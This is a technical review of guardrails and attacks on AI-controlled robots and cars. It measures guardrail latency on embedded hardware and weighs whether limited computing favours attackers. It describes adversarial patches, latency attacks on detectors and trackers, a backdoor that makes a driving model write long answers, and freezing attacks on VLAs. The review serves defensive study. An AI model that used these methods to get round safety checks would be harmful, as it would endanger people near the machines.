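A fast guardrail can still intervene late, because it has to wait for whatever it checks. Wang and colleagues measured how long blocked attacks ran before they ended, as a percentage of the time the same tasks took without a guardrail. When Llama Guard read only the text of the instruction, attacks ran for 2% to 6% of that time, depending on the attack. When it checked the plan, they ran for 30% to 88%, because the planner first had to write the whole plan.

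AgentSpec's checks take no measurable time, but the attacks it blocked ran for 51% to 115% of the normal time. If a robot is told to heat a fork in a microwave, picking up the fork and opening the door may break no rule, so AgentSpec steps in only when the robot is about to switch the microwave on with the fork inside. The attacks RoboGuard blocked took up to 3.8 times as long as normal, because each rejected plan set off another round of planning.

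Checking the plan instead of the instruction did not make the learned guardrails more accurate either. When Llama Guard checked plans, it let through about as much harm and blocked eight times as many harmless tasks. The researchers think this is because verbs in a list of low-level actions look riskier out of context. A later check can use information that the instruction lacks, but a text-only check of the plan gains little of it.

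### Running times on a robot's own computer

Wang and colleagues do not name the hardware that ran the guardrails, so their times could come from servers, which can be much faster than a robot's onboard computer. *Offload or Overload* (2026) ran the same robot software on several computers. One model took about 60 ms to produce a chunk of movements on an A100, a data-centre chip, 144 ms on Jetson Thor and 440 ms on AGX Orin. A mapping program slowed down less, by a factor of 1.6 on Thor and 4.8 on Orin. If Llama Guard and EMBGuard ran on an A100 and slowed down by similar factors, their 0.12 to 0.60 s would become roughly 0.6 to 4.4 s on Orin. Llama Guard 3 Vision also needs 22 GB of memory to hold its 11 billion parameters at 16 bits each.

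There appears to be no published timing of any of the six guardrails on an embedded computer. The nearest measurements come from other kinds of software:

- *SafeGuard ASF* (2026) describes a humanoid robot that watches industrial sites for hazards. Its reasoning module took 850 ms per decision on a Jetson Orin, while separate software kept processing the camera images.
- *Calibrated Predictive Safety for Heterogeneous Robots* (2026) tested a learned model that predicts the results of possible actions and ranks them. A decision took 590 ms on AGX Orin and 165 ms with help from a nearby server, though 0.4% of the server-assisted decisions timed out.
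- *LiteVLA-Edge* (2026) reports 150.5 ms on AGX Orin for a VLA with only 256 million parameters. It produces movements, but a guardrail built on the same small model would have much of the same work to do.

None of these systems could approve each command in a fast control loop. The second one runs outside the loop, and a safety filter that takes 14 ms does the last check.

Larger language models can still be too slow on desktop hardware. *How Long Until Your Robot Ignores You?* (2026) timed models that direct a humanoid robot, including in a safety test with a 500 ms window. An 8-billion-parameter model on a desktop graphics card typically took 1.26 s per turn, and three cloud models took 4.4 to 5.9 s per command. These models were planning as well as judging, so a guardrail that gives a one-word answer should be faster.

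Small models trained for one job are much quicker. In *LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (2026), the model that checks safety conditions around a worker took about 25 ms on an embedded AI chip. The time varied very little over 10,000 runs, which makes it easier to set a deadline. Safe-Guard added 32 ms to a robot policy that takes 92 ms. Safe-Guard has only 1.7 million parameters because it reuses the policy's prediction of what a movement will lead to.

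Safe-Guard also beat much larger models at telling hazards from safe movements. Shan and colleagues scored each detector by averaging the share of hazards it caught and the share of safe movements it allowed. Safe-Guard scored 94.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6-Astra 72.5%, though GPT-6-Astra had no training on these hazards. On four unfamiliar tasks, Safe-Guard's score dropped to 75.9%. It was trained on collisions, slips and similar accidents, so these scores are weak evidence of how well it would stop an attacker trying to get past it.

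A guardrail also slows other programs on the same chip. *EdgePace* (2026) ran language models on three Jetson computers while a robot tracked a moving target. With two widely used programs for running these models, the tracking software missed between 9.5% and 34.8% of its deadlines. A scheduler that gives the sensors priority cut the misses by 50% to 96% compared with a third, unmanaged program, and the language model kept 73% to 98% of its speed. Designers still need to measure the whole machine, because a guardrail that passes a speed test on its own may leave the robot with outdated information about its surroundings.

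### Recognising danger in video

A robot may do something dangerous even when its order and plan look harmless. *HomeSafe-Bench* (Pu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests whether vision-language models can spot such danger from video in time. Its 438 clips come from a physics simulator and a video-generating model. In each clip, annotators marked when the danger first becomes visible and when it can no longer be averted. A warning earns full marks if it comes after the first moment and at least 200 ms before the second.

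InternVL3.5-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, had the highest overall score, 28.42 out of 100. In 54% of the clips, it raised the alarm before any danger was visible. The researchers' own system, HD-Guard, scored 24.94 and raised the alarm too early in 25% of the clips. HD-Guard uses a 9-billion-parameter model to monitor the video and label the situation green, yellow or red. A red label stops the robot immediately, and a yellow label sends the situation to a 30-billion-parameter model for further analysis.

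HD-Guard had the best trade-off between score and speed among the systems that Pu and colleagues timed, but its latency was still 3.10 s. HD-Guard's smaller model took 3.07 s on its own, and a competing model took 6.25 s. A robot arm moving at only 25 cm/s travels 78 cm in 3.10 s. Pu and colleagues don't name their hardware in the main text, but HD-Guard's two models take up about 78 GB at 16 bits, more than the 64 GB of the largest Orin computer, so the latency onboard would probably be longer.

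The researchers argue that HD-Guard makes up for much of the delay by warning 2.39 s early on average. This is weak reassurance, since a premature warning in one clip doesn't offset a late one in another. The scores also seem to depend on the moment the model identifies in the video, regardless of when its answer arrives. By that measure, HD-Guard was on time in only 15% of the clips, and counting its latency could lower that figure. Raising the sampling rate from one frame a second to ten increased the share from 13.7% to 16.2%.

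Every clip contains a hazard, so the benchmark cannot show how often these systems would interrupt a robot that is doing nothing wrong.

### Detecting adversarial patches

Patch detectors only look for parts of an image that resemble an adversarial patch. Many papers call them fast enough for real-time use. *PatchBlock* (Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues, 2026) reports timings on embedded computers, which makes its figures unusually useful. The defence divides an image into tiles and smooths out those with odd statistics before the object detector processes the image. It runs on the main processor and leaves the graphics processor to the object detector.

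PatchBlock took 0.33 s per image on a laptop, 0.78 s on Jetson Orin and 1.38 s on Orin Nano when processing images used to detect people. A car at 50 km/h travels almost 11 m in 0.78 s. Chattopadhyay and colleagues process two to four images together to keep both processors busy, but this does not reduce the delay for any single image. In their comparison, two earlier defences took 0.43 s and 1.13 s per image, while PatchBlock took 0.32 s.

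PatchBlock restored most of the lost detections. On one set of street photographs, a patch cut the detector's score from 100% to 14.28%, and PatchBlock brought it back to 92.86%. These two lower scores match 2/14 and 13/14, which suggests the test was very small.

Faster defences exist. *Fight Fire with Fire* (2023) compared several and found that most took about 0.1 s per image, although ObjectSeeker took more than 2 s. The fastest approach puts a specially trained border around every image to counteract patches. *Defending Person Detection Against Adversarial Patch Attack by using Universal Defensive Frame* (2022) found that this added 5 to 13 ms. But when *A Real-Time Defense Against Object Vanishing Adversarial Patch Attacks for Object Detection* (2024) tested such a border, much of the damage remained. The object detector scored 0.20 on attacked images and 0.43 on clean ones, on a scale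 from 0 to 1.

That last study is about self-driving cars, but it measured speed on a T4, a server graphics card. No published work seems to have timed a patch detector on a car's actual computer. PatchBlock's Orin result is the closest substitute, because NVIDIA also sells a version of the Orin chip for cars.

### How much delay a driving network tolerates

Whether a car can tolerate such delays depends on how well its driving software handles old images. In the simulated drives mentioned earlier, Weng and Yun delayed the commands of a network that steers, accelerates and brakes using images from a single camera. They ran each setting 12 times, covering two routes in each of two towns at three levels of traffic.

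With delays of up to 100 ms, the car completed 92% to 100% of its routes but collided in up to 25% of runs. At 200 ms, it completed 0% to 8% of its routes and collided in 83% to 100% of runs.

With 12 runs, a completion rate of 8% means one completed route, and a setting with no completed routes could still have a true rate of about 20%. The drop between 100 and 200 ms is far too large to be due to chance, but the exact limit is uncertain.

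A bigger problem is that the researchers changed two things at once. For delays of 100 ms or more, they also made the time between commands equal to the delay. At 200 ms, the car therefore acted on old images and received only five new commands a second, compared with 20 at the shortest setting. A guardrail can avoid slowing the commands by starting on each new image before it has finished with the last. The experiment may overstate the harm from such a guardrail, because it didn't separate the effect of the delay from the effect of less frequent commands.

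If the rough limit is 100 ms, a driving network that needs 60 ms leaves at most 40 ms for any check that must finish before the command goes out. A check as quick as Safe-Guard would fit, but PatchBlock on Orin would take nearly 20 times the available time.

Weng and Yun also found that a long delay did less damage when it occurred only in certain places. A network that always used full-resolution images, with a delay of 150 ms, had collisions in 58% of its runs. Another version used full resolution only near traffic lights and smaller images, with a delay of 100 ms, elsewhere. It had no collisions in 12 runs and ran 17 red lights, compared with 43 for a network that always used the smaller images. The simulator supplied the locations of the lights, which a real car could get from a map. A slow guardrail might also be practical if it runs only where the car needs it and the car can identify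 those places in advance.

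## The argument that limited computing favours the attacker

A guardrail that takes 10 ms fits into many control loops, but it has to run again in every cycle, on every machine, for as long as the machine moves. An attacker can take months to prepare and needs to act only once. Kurshan, Xie and Franzon (2025), in *3D Guard-Layer*, argue that AI systems running on small local computers have few defences beyond encryption because they lack the resources, and that attacks therefore do more damage there. They do not compare the same attack on a small and a large computer. Their claim also rests on several premises that need separate evidence:

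- The attacker can do the difficult computing in advance, once, on large machines, while an onboard guardrail gets only milliseconds per decision.
- An attack that works on one machine also works on identical machines, until the manufacturer has updated them all.
- The attacker can rehearse against a copy of the guardrail before acting.
- A guardrail with more computing power would stop more attacks.

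People who make the argument rarely state the last premise, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it.

### What each side pays

Suppose an attacker rents a data-centre graphics processor for 1,000 hours to optimise one adversarial patch. At an assumed $3 an hour, this costs $3,000. The defender runs a 10 ms check 20 times a second in each car, which takes up 20% of the onboard computer's time. If 100,000 cars each drive for an hour a day, the check uses 20,000 computer-hours every day, 20 times what the attacker used in total.

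The totals are misleading, though. If the onboard computer draws 60 watts, the check uses 12 watt-hours per car per day, which costs a fraction of a cent. The important question is whether each car can spare a fifth of its computer's capacity, and that doesn't depend on the size of the fleet. If the cars can't spare it and the manufacturer has to add $100 of hardware to each, the defence costs $10 million for 100,000 cars. That expense is a real disadvantage for the defender, but it doesn't make the defence technically infeasible.

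The defender can also compute in advance. A manufacturer that uses 100,000 processor-hours to train its guardrail uses 100 times as much computing as the attacker, or one hour per car. The car then applies the result in 10 ms. A check can be both quick and strong, as in cryptography, where a small processor can verify a full-length message authentication code in a fraction of a millisecond, but an attacker with a data centre still can't forge one. However, nobody has found a check for camera images that favours the defender nearly as much.

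### One attack for a whole fleet

Song, Yan and Tan (2019), in *Moving Target Defense for Embedded Deep Visual Sensing against Adversarial Examples*, describe how model reuse helps the attacker. Manufacturers usually train one model, install it in every product and leave it unchanged until the next software upgrade. An attacker can buy one product, extract the model from its memory and take as long as needed to build adversarial examples that threaten every product containing the same model. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) adds that security fixes take time to reach machines, and some machines never receive them.

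The clearest measurement of attack reuse involves passwords. Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues (2026), in *Cybersecurity AI*, used an AI tool to find flaws in consumer robots. All the robot lawnmowers of one brand had the same login credentials, which gave access to at least 267 connected robots. An adversarial patch is harder to reuse than a shared password because its effect depends on the light, the camera angle and the surroundings.

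Evidence on how well patches transfer between models is mixed. *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that most earlier patches for VLAs were tied to one model and worked much less well on unfamiliar or retrained ones. The paper's new patch did transfer across several models, tasks and camera positions. One likely reason is that different VLAs represent images in similar ways. In a comparison of two models, a linear formula predicted about 65% of the variation in one model's internal image features from the other's.

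Song and colleagues propose giving each machine a different model. A car's computer would randomly alter the factory model's parameters and retrain the model while otherwise idle. They tested this on small pictures of digits, everyday objects and road signs. Adversarial examples made for the factory model still misled a retrained model in 7% to 17% of cases.

Such a defence would make it hard to disable a whole fleet at once, but it protects less well against an attacker who doesn't care which car they fool. If each passing car had an independent 7% chance of being fooled, the attacker would have about even odds of fooling at least one of the next ten. Song and colleagues therefore have each car run several retrained models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of attack. Running the models one after another, and stopping once the answer is clear, cut the time on an NVIDIA Jetson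 board by a factor of up to five. An attacker with enough access to a particular car could still extract its models, but could also tamper with its brakes.

### Rehearsing against a fixed guardrail

Security engineers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except a secret key, a rule known as Kerckhoffs's principle. A guardrail that is identical in every product has no such key, so an attacker with a copy can test attacks on it without setting off an alarm. The guardrail has to be fast because computing and time are limited, and this also makes the attacker's tests fast. Suppose it takes 10 ms to check each attempt and blocks 99% of them. If the attempts are independent, the attacker needs 100 tries on average to find one that gets through, which takes one second.

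*Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) describes an extreme case, a backdoor that responds to its trigger only occasionally. A defender who tests the model on a limited number of inputs may see too little evidence to notice it. The attacker keeps a copy of the model, tries many variants of an input and submits only one that works.

A guardrail's score against a fixed list of attacks can therefore overstate its protection. Google DeepMind's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) criticises much academic work on these grounds and recommends testing each defence with attacks optimised against it.

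The advantage can shift to the defender when the attacker has no copy of the defender's model. *Whetstones* (2026) studies malware that evolves to escape a detector. The attacker had to test each variant on a live system, and each ten-minute round showed only whether the variant had succeeded. The defender could train offline on 884,000 harmless events. The paper estimates that the defender had 10,000 to 100,000 times as much data as the attacker. Each new version of the detector also makes what the attacker has learned less useful, so frequent updates help even if each one improves detection only slightly. *Morphence-2.0* (2022) applies a similar idea to image classifiers by replacing a pool of models after a set number of queries.

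Cars and robots fall between these cases. Anyone can buy one, but extracting and running its software may be difficult. Much of the attacker's advantage therefore comes from acting after the manufacturer has settled on a guardrail. A car with far more computing power would have the same weakness if its software never changed.

### Whether more computing would help

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) measured how often attacks on OpenAI's reasoning models succeeded as the models were given more computing time to reason. The success rate often fell towards zero when the rules were clear, as in an arithmetic problem with inserted text that the model had to ignore, but attackers kept finding wordings that worked when a safety policy left room for interpretation.

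Longer thinking helped much less against altered images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) points out that it reduced the attack success rate in the OpenAI experiment only from 46% to 39%. In the paper's own tests, extra computing helped far more once developers had trained the model to withstand attacked images. That training alone raised performance on questions about such images from 0% to about 60%.

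Training happens in advance and doesn't have to slow the finished model, so for attacks through the camera, weak training may be a bigger problem than a slow onboard computer. Neither study tested cars or robots. A machine that must respond within 50 ms also has no time for long reasoning, even where such reasoning works.

### What a proof costs

Attackers have broken many defences that had passed their inventors' tests. Some researchers have therefore looked for certificates, which prove that no sufficiently small change to an image can alter a classifier's answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, add random noise to an image many times, run the classifier on every noisy copy and take the most common answer. If that answer has a probability *p* above one half, no change smaller than

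*R* = *σ* Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*p*)

can alter it. Here *σ* is the strength of the noise, and Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all the colour values, each on a scale from 0 to 1. With *σ* = 0.5 and *p* = 90%, *R* is 0.64.

Most of the computing load comes from estimating *p*. Even if every noisy copy gets the same answer, 100 runs support a certificate of at most 1.5*σ* at 99.9% confidence, and 100,000 runs extend it only to 3.8*σ*. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 runs per image, which took a desktop graphics card 15 s for a tiny image from the CIFAR-10 collection and 110 s for a larger one from ImageNet. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.5 km in 110 s. Taking the most common answer from 100 runs took only 0.15 s, but this doesn't produce a certificate.

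Newer methods are much faster. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noisy runs with an approximate formula, so the certificate is only as reliable as the approximation. Certification time fell from 91.8 s to 2.8 s for a CIFAR-10 classifier on a Jetson Orin Nano, and from 690.9 s to 1.4 s for a smaller classifier on a Raspberry Pi 4, a cheap hobby computer. Even 1.4 s is 28 cycles of a control loop that runs 20 times a second.

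*RRISE* (Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues, 2026) does most of its computing offline. It trains a second network to predict the outcome of the noisy runs, so that certifying an image takes a single run. The share of images that the system classified correctly and certified was at most 0.84 percentage points lower than with 10,000 runs per image. The method had saved as much computing as the offline stage used after 50,000 to 100,000 images, which a camera taking 20 images a second produces in 42 to 83 minutes. The defender, like the attacker, can therefore compute once and reuse the result. However, the guarantee is weaker. In the main comparison it could fail for up to a quarter of inputs. It also assumes that new images resemble those used for calibration, and an attacker can choose images that don't.

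Another limitation, besides speed, is that these certificates cover only small changes spread across an image. Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of ImageNet test images as correctly classified under any change of size less than 0.5. A patch that covers 5% of an ImageNet-sized picture and shifts each colour value there by half its range makes a change of size about 43.

Certificates designed for patches can be fast. One version of *PatchCURE* (2023) runs at about the speed of an undefended model. It classified 78.3% of unaltered ImageNet images correctly, but it could guarantee a correct answer for only 44.2% of the images if a patch was added.

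Theoretical work on guardrails for language models supports the view that limited computing favours the attacker. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, under cryptographic assumptions, there are models for which no much weaker filter can catch every harmful prompt. They acknowledge that the model in their proof is contrived, so the result rules out a universal guarantee but doesn't predict how often a real guardrail fails.

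### What a physical attacker has to overcome

An attack on a stored image only has to work once, under conditions the attacker controls. A car that approaches a patch from 50 m away at 50 km/h takes about 72 images of it, at changing distances and angles. If a guardrail had only a 5% chance of spotting the patch in each image, and the chances were independent, it would spot the patch at least once in 97.5% of approaches. The real figure would be lower because successive images are similar and an attacker can optimise the patch for the whole approach. Checking often also causes more false alarms, so the guardrail would need to see several suspicious images before it intervened.

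Physical attackers also need access to a suitable place. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports attacks on software that maps the road ahead of a self-driving car. The researchers had to work from the roadside, with patches of fixed size or a flashlight of limited power, and find stretches where the two sides of the road differed in shape. The attacks worked in five such scenes despite these restrictions.

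A machine with several kinds of sensors is harder to fool. If an attack on the camera works half the time and an independent attack on the laser scanner works a fifth of the time, both work together only a tenth of the time. But the attacks may not be independent, since one specially shaped object might mislead both sensors. Comparing sensors takes far less computing than running a second large model, but an attacker can still trigger the fallback just by making the sensors disagree. The fallback also matters for latency attacks. Gu, Gao and colleagues (2026) explain in *Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* that these attacks endanger a machine only if it has too little spare time and handles late answers badly.

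The strongest objection is that a defender doesn't always have to recognise an attack. A speed limit in a motor controller compares two numbers, which takes microseconds, and an attacker can't change the result by spending 1,000 hours optimising a patch. Reducing a robot arm's top speed from 1 m/s to 0.25 m/s cuts its maximum kinetic energy by 94%, whatever made it move. The arm then works more slowly, and like the safety filters described earlier, speed limits allow slow but harmful movements and rely on correct measurements.

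Experiments in ordinary computer security are another reason to be cautious about claiming that attackers have a general advantage. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025), an earlier paper with the same main title as the lawnmower study, compared AI agents that attacked and defended computers in hacking contests. The two sides performed almost equally well under realistic constraints. Attacks with several stages often didn't finish within the 15 minutes allowed. Defenders were often quicker to find and block dangerous inputs, though this sometimes disrupted the service they were protecting.

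### What would refute each premise

The table lists the premises on both sides. "Argued" means the claim is plausible but nobody appears to have measured it on AI-controlled machines.

| Premise | Standing | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Having only milliseconds per decision makes a guardrail weak | Argued; cryptographic checks are a counterexample outside perception | A fast guardrail for camera images that withstands well-funded attackers who know how it works |
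| One attack works across a fleet | Measured for shared passwords; measured in part for learned components | Attacks developed on one machine that usually fail on others with the same software |
| Manufacturers update machines too slowly | Argued | Records of fleets that receive fixes before attackers can reuse an attack |
| Rehearsing on a copy helps the attacker | Measured for software and stored images; argued for moving machines | Attackers with a copy who succeed no more often than attackers without one |
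| More computing would stop more attacks | Measured for language models: often true for text, much less so for images | Guardrails that stop no more attacks when given ten times the computing |
| A weak filter cannot catch everything | Proved for contrived models, under cryptographic assumptions | An error in the proof; a fast way to break the cryptography would remove its basis |
| Changing views and multiple sensors make physical attacks difficult | Argued here from simple probabilities; some restrictions observed in road tests | Attacks that succeed as often on moving machines with several sensors as on single images |
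| Physical limits bound harm without recognising the attack | Follows from physics if the limit works and its measurements are correct | Serious harm from attacked machines that stayed within limits meant to prevent it |

Even if all the premises about the attacker were true, they would not establish how much of the attacker's advantage comes from limited computing. A direct test would fit the same machine with a small computer and then a large one, each running the best guardrail it can run in time. Attackers who know both guardrails would then try to defeat each one with the same budget. If they succeeded equally often against both, limited computing would not be the source of their advantage. No such experiment appears to have been published.

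## Attacks tested in simulators and on recorded data

Researchers have tested many attacks in simulators or on recorded camera images instead of on real machines. Some of these are latency attacks, which give a model so much extra work that even a correct answer comes too late. If a car travelling at 50 km/h takes one second to locate a pedestrian, it gets 14 m closer to them in that time.

### How one input creates extra work

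A latency attack can overload a system with one input of ordinary size, whereas overloading a website usually takes a flood of requests. In most latency attacks, according to a survey by Gu and colleagues, the input makes an early stage of the software pass far more items than usual to the next stage, which has to process them all. The items may be candidate boxes, tracked objects or generated tokens.

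Many object detectors propose several overlapping boxes for each object. A step called non-maximum suppression (NMS) then keeps the most confident box and deletes the ones that overlap it too much. In the worst case it compares every pair of boxes, which takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons for *n* boxes. That is 4,950 comparisons for 100 boxes and about 100 times as many, 499,500, for 1,000 boxes.

Latency usually grows much more slowly than the worst-case number of comparisons, because graphics processors make many comparisons at once and the rest of the detector takes as long as before. In Groundswell, an attack that the survey describes, the number of boxes rose from 101 to about 19,000. This raises the worst-case number of comparisons about 36,000-fold, but the detector's total latency rose from 15.2 to 41.4 ms. The detector also found only 18% of the objects it had found before. A milder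 version of the attack preserved 64% of them and raised latency to 24 ms.

Tracking software has a similar weakness. It compares each new box with every object it is already tracking. It also keeps objects on its list for a while after they disappear, in case something has briefly blocked the view, so false objects accumulate. If 100 new ones appear in every frame and the tracker keeps each for 30 frames, it soon has 3,000 false objects on its list and makes 300,000 comparisons per frame.

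A model's computation grows in proportion to the number of tokens it generates. A 7-billion-parameter model on a Jetson AGX Orin needs at least 69 ms per token, so 100 extra tokens add at least 6.9 s. An attacker cannot lengthen the output of a VLA that always produces seven numbers per movement, but can lengthen that of a driving model that writes out its reasoning. The survey describes a backdoor that makes such a driving model write abnormally long answers when a certain reflection appears in the camera image.

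### When a slower model becomes a failing system

A large slowdown in one stage may have no effect on the machine. Suppose the stages run one after another and normally take a total time *T*. The attacked stage accounts for a share *f* of that time, and the attack makes it *A* times slower. By Gu and colleagues' calculation, the software misses its deadline *D* only if

*A* > 1 + (*D*/*T* − 1)/*f*

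A camera that delivers 30 images a second leaves a system about 33 ms to process each one. If processing takes 20 ms, including 2 ms for tracking, an attacker has to make the tracker more than 7.5 times slower to cause a missed deadline. Adding a 10 ms guardrail that runs in sequence with the rest lowers that factor to 2.5, because it uses up most of the spare time. A guardrail can therefore make a latency attack easier even if it never makes a mistake.

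Missed deadlines can also add up. If images arrive every 33 ms and each takes 40 ms to process, software that processes every image is about 0.7 s behind after 100 images. Software that skips to the newest image avoids the backlog but processes fewer images. Queues can also delay other machines. In GateDrain, another attack in the survey, a device processes easy images itself and sends doubtful ones to a shared server. Slightly altered images raised the share it sent from 46% to almost 100%. The load on the server roughly doubled, and in a simulation of a server near capacity, other users' longest waits grew about tenfold.

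When the software misses its deadline, the outcome depends on the fallback. A car that keeps following its last command, for example, may hit whatever is in front of it.

### Simulated crashes

*SlowTrack* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2023) was the first latency attack on a car's detector and tracker together. The attacker knew everything about the detector but not the tracker's exact settings. On recorded street video, almost invisible changes to the images raised the latency of one common combination of detector and tracker from about 21 ms to 1,082 ms on a desktop graphics card.

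The researchers then tested the attack in a simulator on Apollo, the driving software of the Chinese company Baidu. In one scenario another car changed lanes, and in the other the car came to a junction with a stop sign. They ran each scenario ten times with each of four combinations of detector and tracker, and the car crashed in 76 of the 80 runs (95%). The paper's introduction gives 70%, which does not match its results table. Two earlier attacks, aimed only at the detector, caused crashes in 20% and 41% of runs, and the car never crashed without an attack.

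However, Ma and colleagues measured the delays separately and inserted them into the simulation, so the simulated car never processed an attacked image. The crash rate is good evidence of what a delay of a second or more does to this software, and it fits the simulated drives described earlier, in which control broke down at around 150 ms. It does not show that a roadside attacker could cause such a delay, although *SlowPerception* (2024) reports an average delay of 2.5 s using projected patterns.

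In the same study, latency under attack, averaged over the four combinations, was only 7% lower on the newest of the three graphics cards than on the oldest. A likely reason is that much of the tracking runs on the main processor, which a better graphics card does not speed up. The way the tracker handles false objects affected latency under this attack far more than the power of the card did.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Impact Analysis of Inference Time Attack of Perception Sensors on Autonomous Vehicles*, ran the attacked model itself in the simulated car. Their detector, Pix2seq, outputs the positions and types of objects as a sequence of tokens and stops when it produces an end marker. The attack makes the end marker less likely, so the detector keeps producing tokens. They gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and assumed the attacker had put a sticker on the car's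 camera or beside the road.

The detector's latency rose from about 0.1 s to 3.2 s, and a car at 50 km/h travels 44 m in 3.2 s. In the first scenario, the car had to follow or stop behind another vehicle. It collided in all 40 attacked runs and in none of the normal ones, so the true collision rate under attack in this set-up is very probably above 90%. In the second scenario, at a junction with traffic lights, the attacked car drove through a red light without slowing down. The researchers give an example of this but no rate.

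The attacked detector also reported wrong objects, so the collisions were not due to delay alone. The car's control software tried to compensate for old information by predicting where other vehicles would be, but it looked only about 2 s ahead, less than the delay. The choice of detector also matters because Pix2seq, unlike most detectors, has no fixed amount of work per image. A limit on the number of tokens would have stopped it from generating output for three seconds, but Chen and colleagues did not test one.

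### Smaller effects in later tests

In independent tests, *Latency NMS Attacks* (2025) found that earlier NMS attacks published at leading conferences had very limited effects in realistic settings. According to the survey by Gu and colleagues, the study covered four attacks, 15 versions of the YOLO detector and seven hardware platforms. Images made for one version or size of detector did not work on another. From separate measurements of how long NMS takes, the researchers calculated that no attack could produce enough boxes to make it take even 100 ms on a graphics processor. On a main processor, NMS could take up to 2 s with an older detector but less than half a second with a newer one, because the newer one passes on fewer boxes. Better hardware and a lower software limit on the number of boxes therefore both help against these attacks.

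Several recent detectors do not use NMS and take the same time for every image. In *TrackFlood*, Gu, Singh-Smith and colleagues (2026) tested whether this solves the problem. They again assumed that the attacker has full knowledge of the detector. For each detector, they created one fixed pattern that an attacker could add to every image without further computing. They tested the patterns on 593 recorded driving images not used to create them, and measured all times on a Jetson AGX Orin.

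The detectors' latency changed by at most 1%, but the false objects slowed the tracker that processed their output. With ByteTrack, a widely used tracker, and a pattern too faint for people to notice, total latency rose by between 9% and 47%, depending on the detector. The system still processed every image within the 33 ms deadline. It failed badly only when the researchers allowed changes four times as large, which made the worst combination 13.5 times slower and caused it to miss every deadline.

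Even a small delay can cause more missed deadlines when a system has little time to spare, as a slower tracker in the same study shows. BoT-SORT first estimates how the camera has moved, which takes a long time for every image, attacked or not. With the slowest of the three detectors, it already missed 70% of its deadlines under an even fainter pattern that had almost no effect on latency. The standard pattern added only about 5% to the latency but raised the share of missed deadlines to 85%.

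### Limiting the work

The usual remedy is a work budget, a limit on how many items a stage may process. Its effect depends on whether it applies before or after the computationally heavy step. If NMS receives 19,000 boxes and may output only 300, it may still have to compare all 19,000 before it discards the rest. Limiting its output protects the tracker that comes next, but to protect NMS itself, the software has to discard boxes before comparing them. For a model that generates tokens, limiting the output also limits the work, because the model generates each token by a separate computation.

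In the independent test of NMS attacks, lowering the limit on boxes per image from 300 to 10 left 6 to 8 boxes per attacked image, about as many as in a normal image. But the researchers had chosen 10 to suit ordinary photographs, and a busy street can easily contain more than ten people and vehicles. Even a suitable limit doesn't fully protect the tracker, because it restricts only the new objects in each frame, and objects from earlier frames still accumulate.

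On an Orin, the SlowTrack attack raised the tracker's latency from 3.3 to 139.9 ms. TrackShield, a defence that Gu and colleagues describe in their survey, limits both the new boxes and the remembered objects that the tracker compares. These limits cut the latency to 12.6 ms, and also deleting objects that were probably false cut it to 6.3 ms. The whole system then missed a 50 ms deadline in 0.7% of frames instead of all of them. The defence took about 1 ms.

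TrackShield counters the delay effectively and with little computation, but the tracker's results remained poor. SlowTrack had reduced its accuracy score from 57 to 1, and TrackShield did not restore it. A car protected this way gets its information on time, but much of it is wrong. The tests also covered only attacks made without knowledge of the defence.

The TrackFlood study tested a simpler limit, which let only the detector's ten most confident objects through to the tracker. The detector reported about 23 objects per normal image. The limit removed almost all of the attack's 8% slowdown, but the tracker received only 42% of the objects in normal traffic. An attacker who knows the limit could also try to make the detector more confident in false objects than in real ones, so that the real ones are discarded. This limit would probably do more harm than an 8% slowdown. A limit of 40 objects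 kept 97% of the objects in normal traffic and would still stop a much larger flood of false ones.

### Robots that fail or freeze

Most attacks on VLAs try to change or stop the robot's movements rather than affect its computing time. Many do this through the camera image. Li and colleagues explain that a VLA's visual encoder, which turns images into numbers, usually comes from a model trained on pictures and text from the internet and changes little or not at all during training for the robot. An attacker may therefore be able to study the encoder without having the robot's own model.

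The Embedding Disruption Patch Attack (2025), which Gu and colleagues review, places a patch in the camera's view to break the link between what the robot sees and its instructions. The robot then repeats wrong movements until the task fails. Its designers describe the patch as model-agnostic, meaning they did not tailor it to a single VLA. Like the transferable patch described earlier, it weakens the common assumption that an attacker must have a copy of the exact model. A 2026 attack called MAVLA is meant to do the same by altering several kinds of input together.

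A patch that modestly disturbs each step can greatly reduce a robot's success on a long task, because small errors add up. If a robot has a 98% chance of completing each step of a ten-step task, it finishes the task 82% of the time. If a patch lowers that chance to 85%, the robot finishes only 20% of the time. These numbers are illustrative and treat the steps as independent, which real steps are not. A patch may do much less damage in short tasks.

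A failed task may be harmless or dangerous to people nearby. ANNIE (2025) shows more about the danger because it sorts outcomes into three categories of severity, based on international safety standards: critical, dangerous and risky. Its attack altered individual camera frames and caused safety violations in more than half of attempts across the three categories. ANNIE also repeated the attack on a physical robot.

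Other attacks, such as the freezing attacks mentioned earlier, make the robot stop. One of these, FreezeVLA (2025), needs only one altered image. Across three VLAs and four sets of simulated tasks, it froze the robots in 76.2% of cases on average, and an image often worked with instructions it had not been made for. FreezeVLA optimises the images against the models, which normally requires access to a model's parameters or those of a close substitute. The model still produces outputs on time, so a monitor that checks only for missed deadlines would not detect the attack. A timer that raises an alarm when the robot has a task but does not move might detect it, but would also go off when a robot was waiting for good reason.

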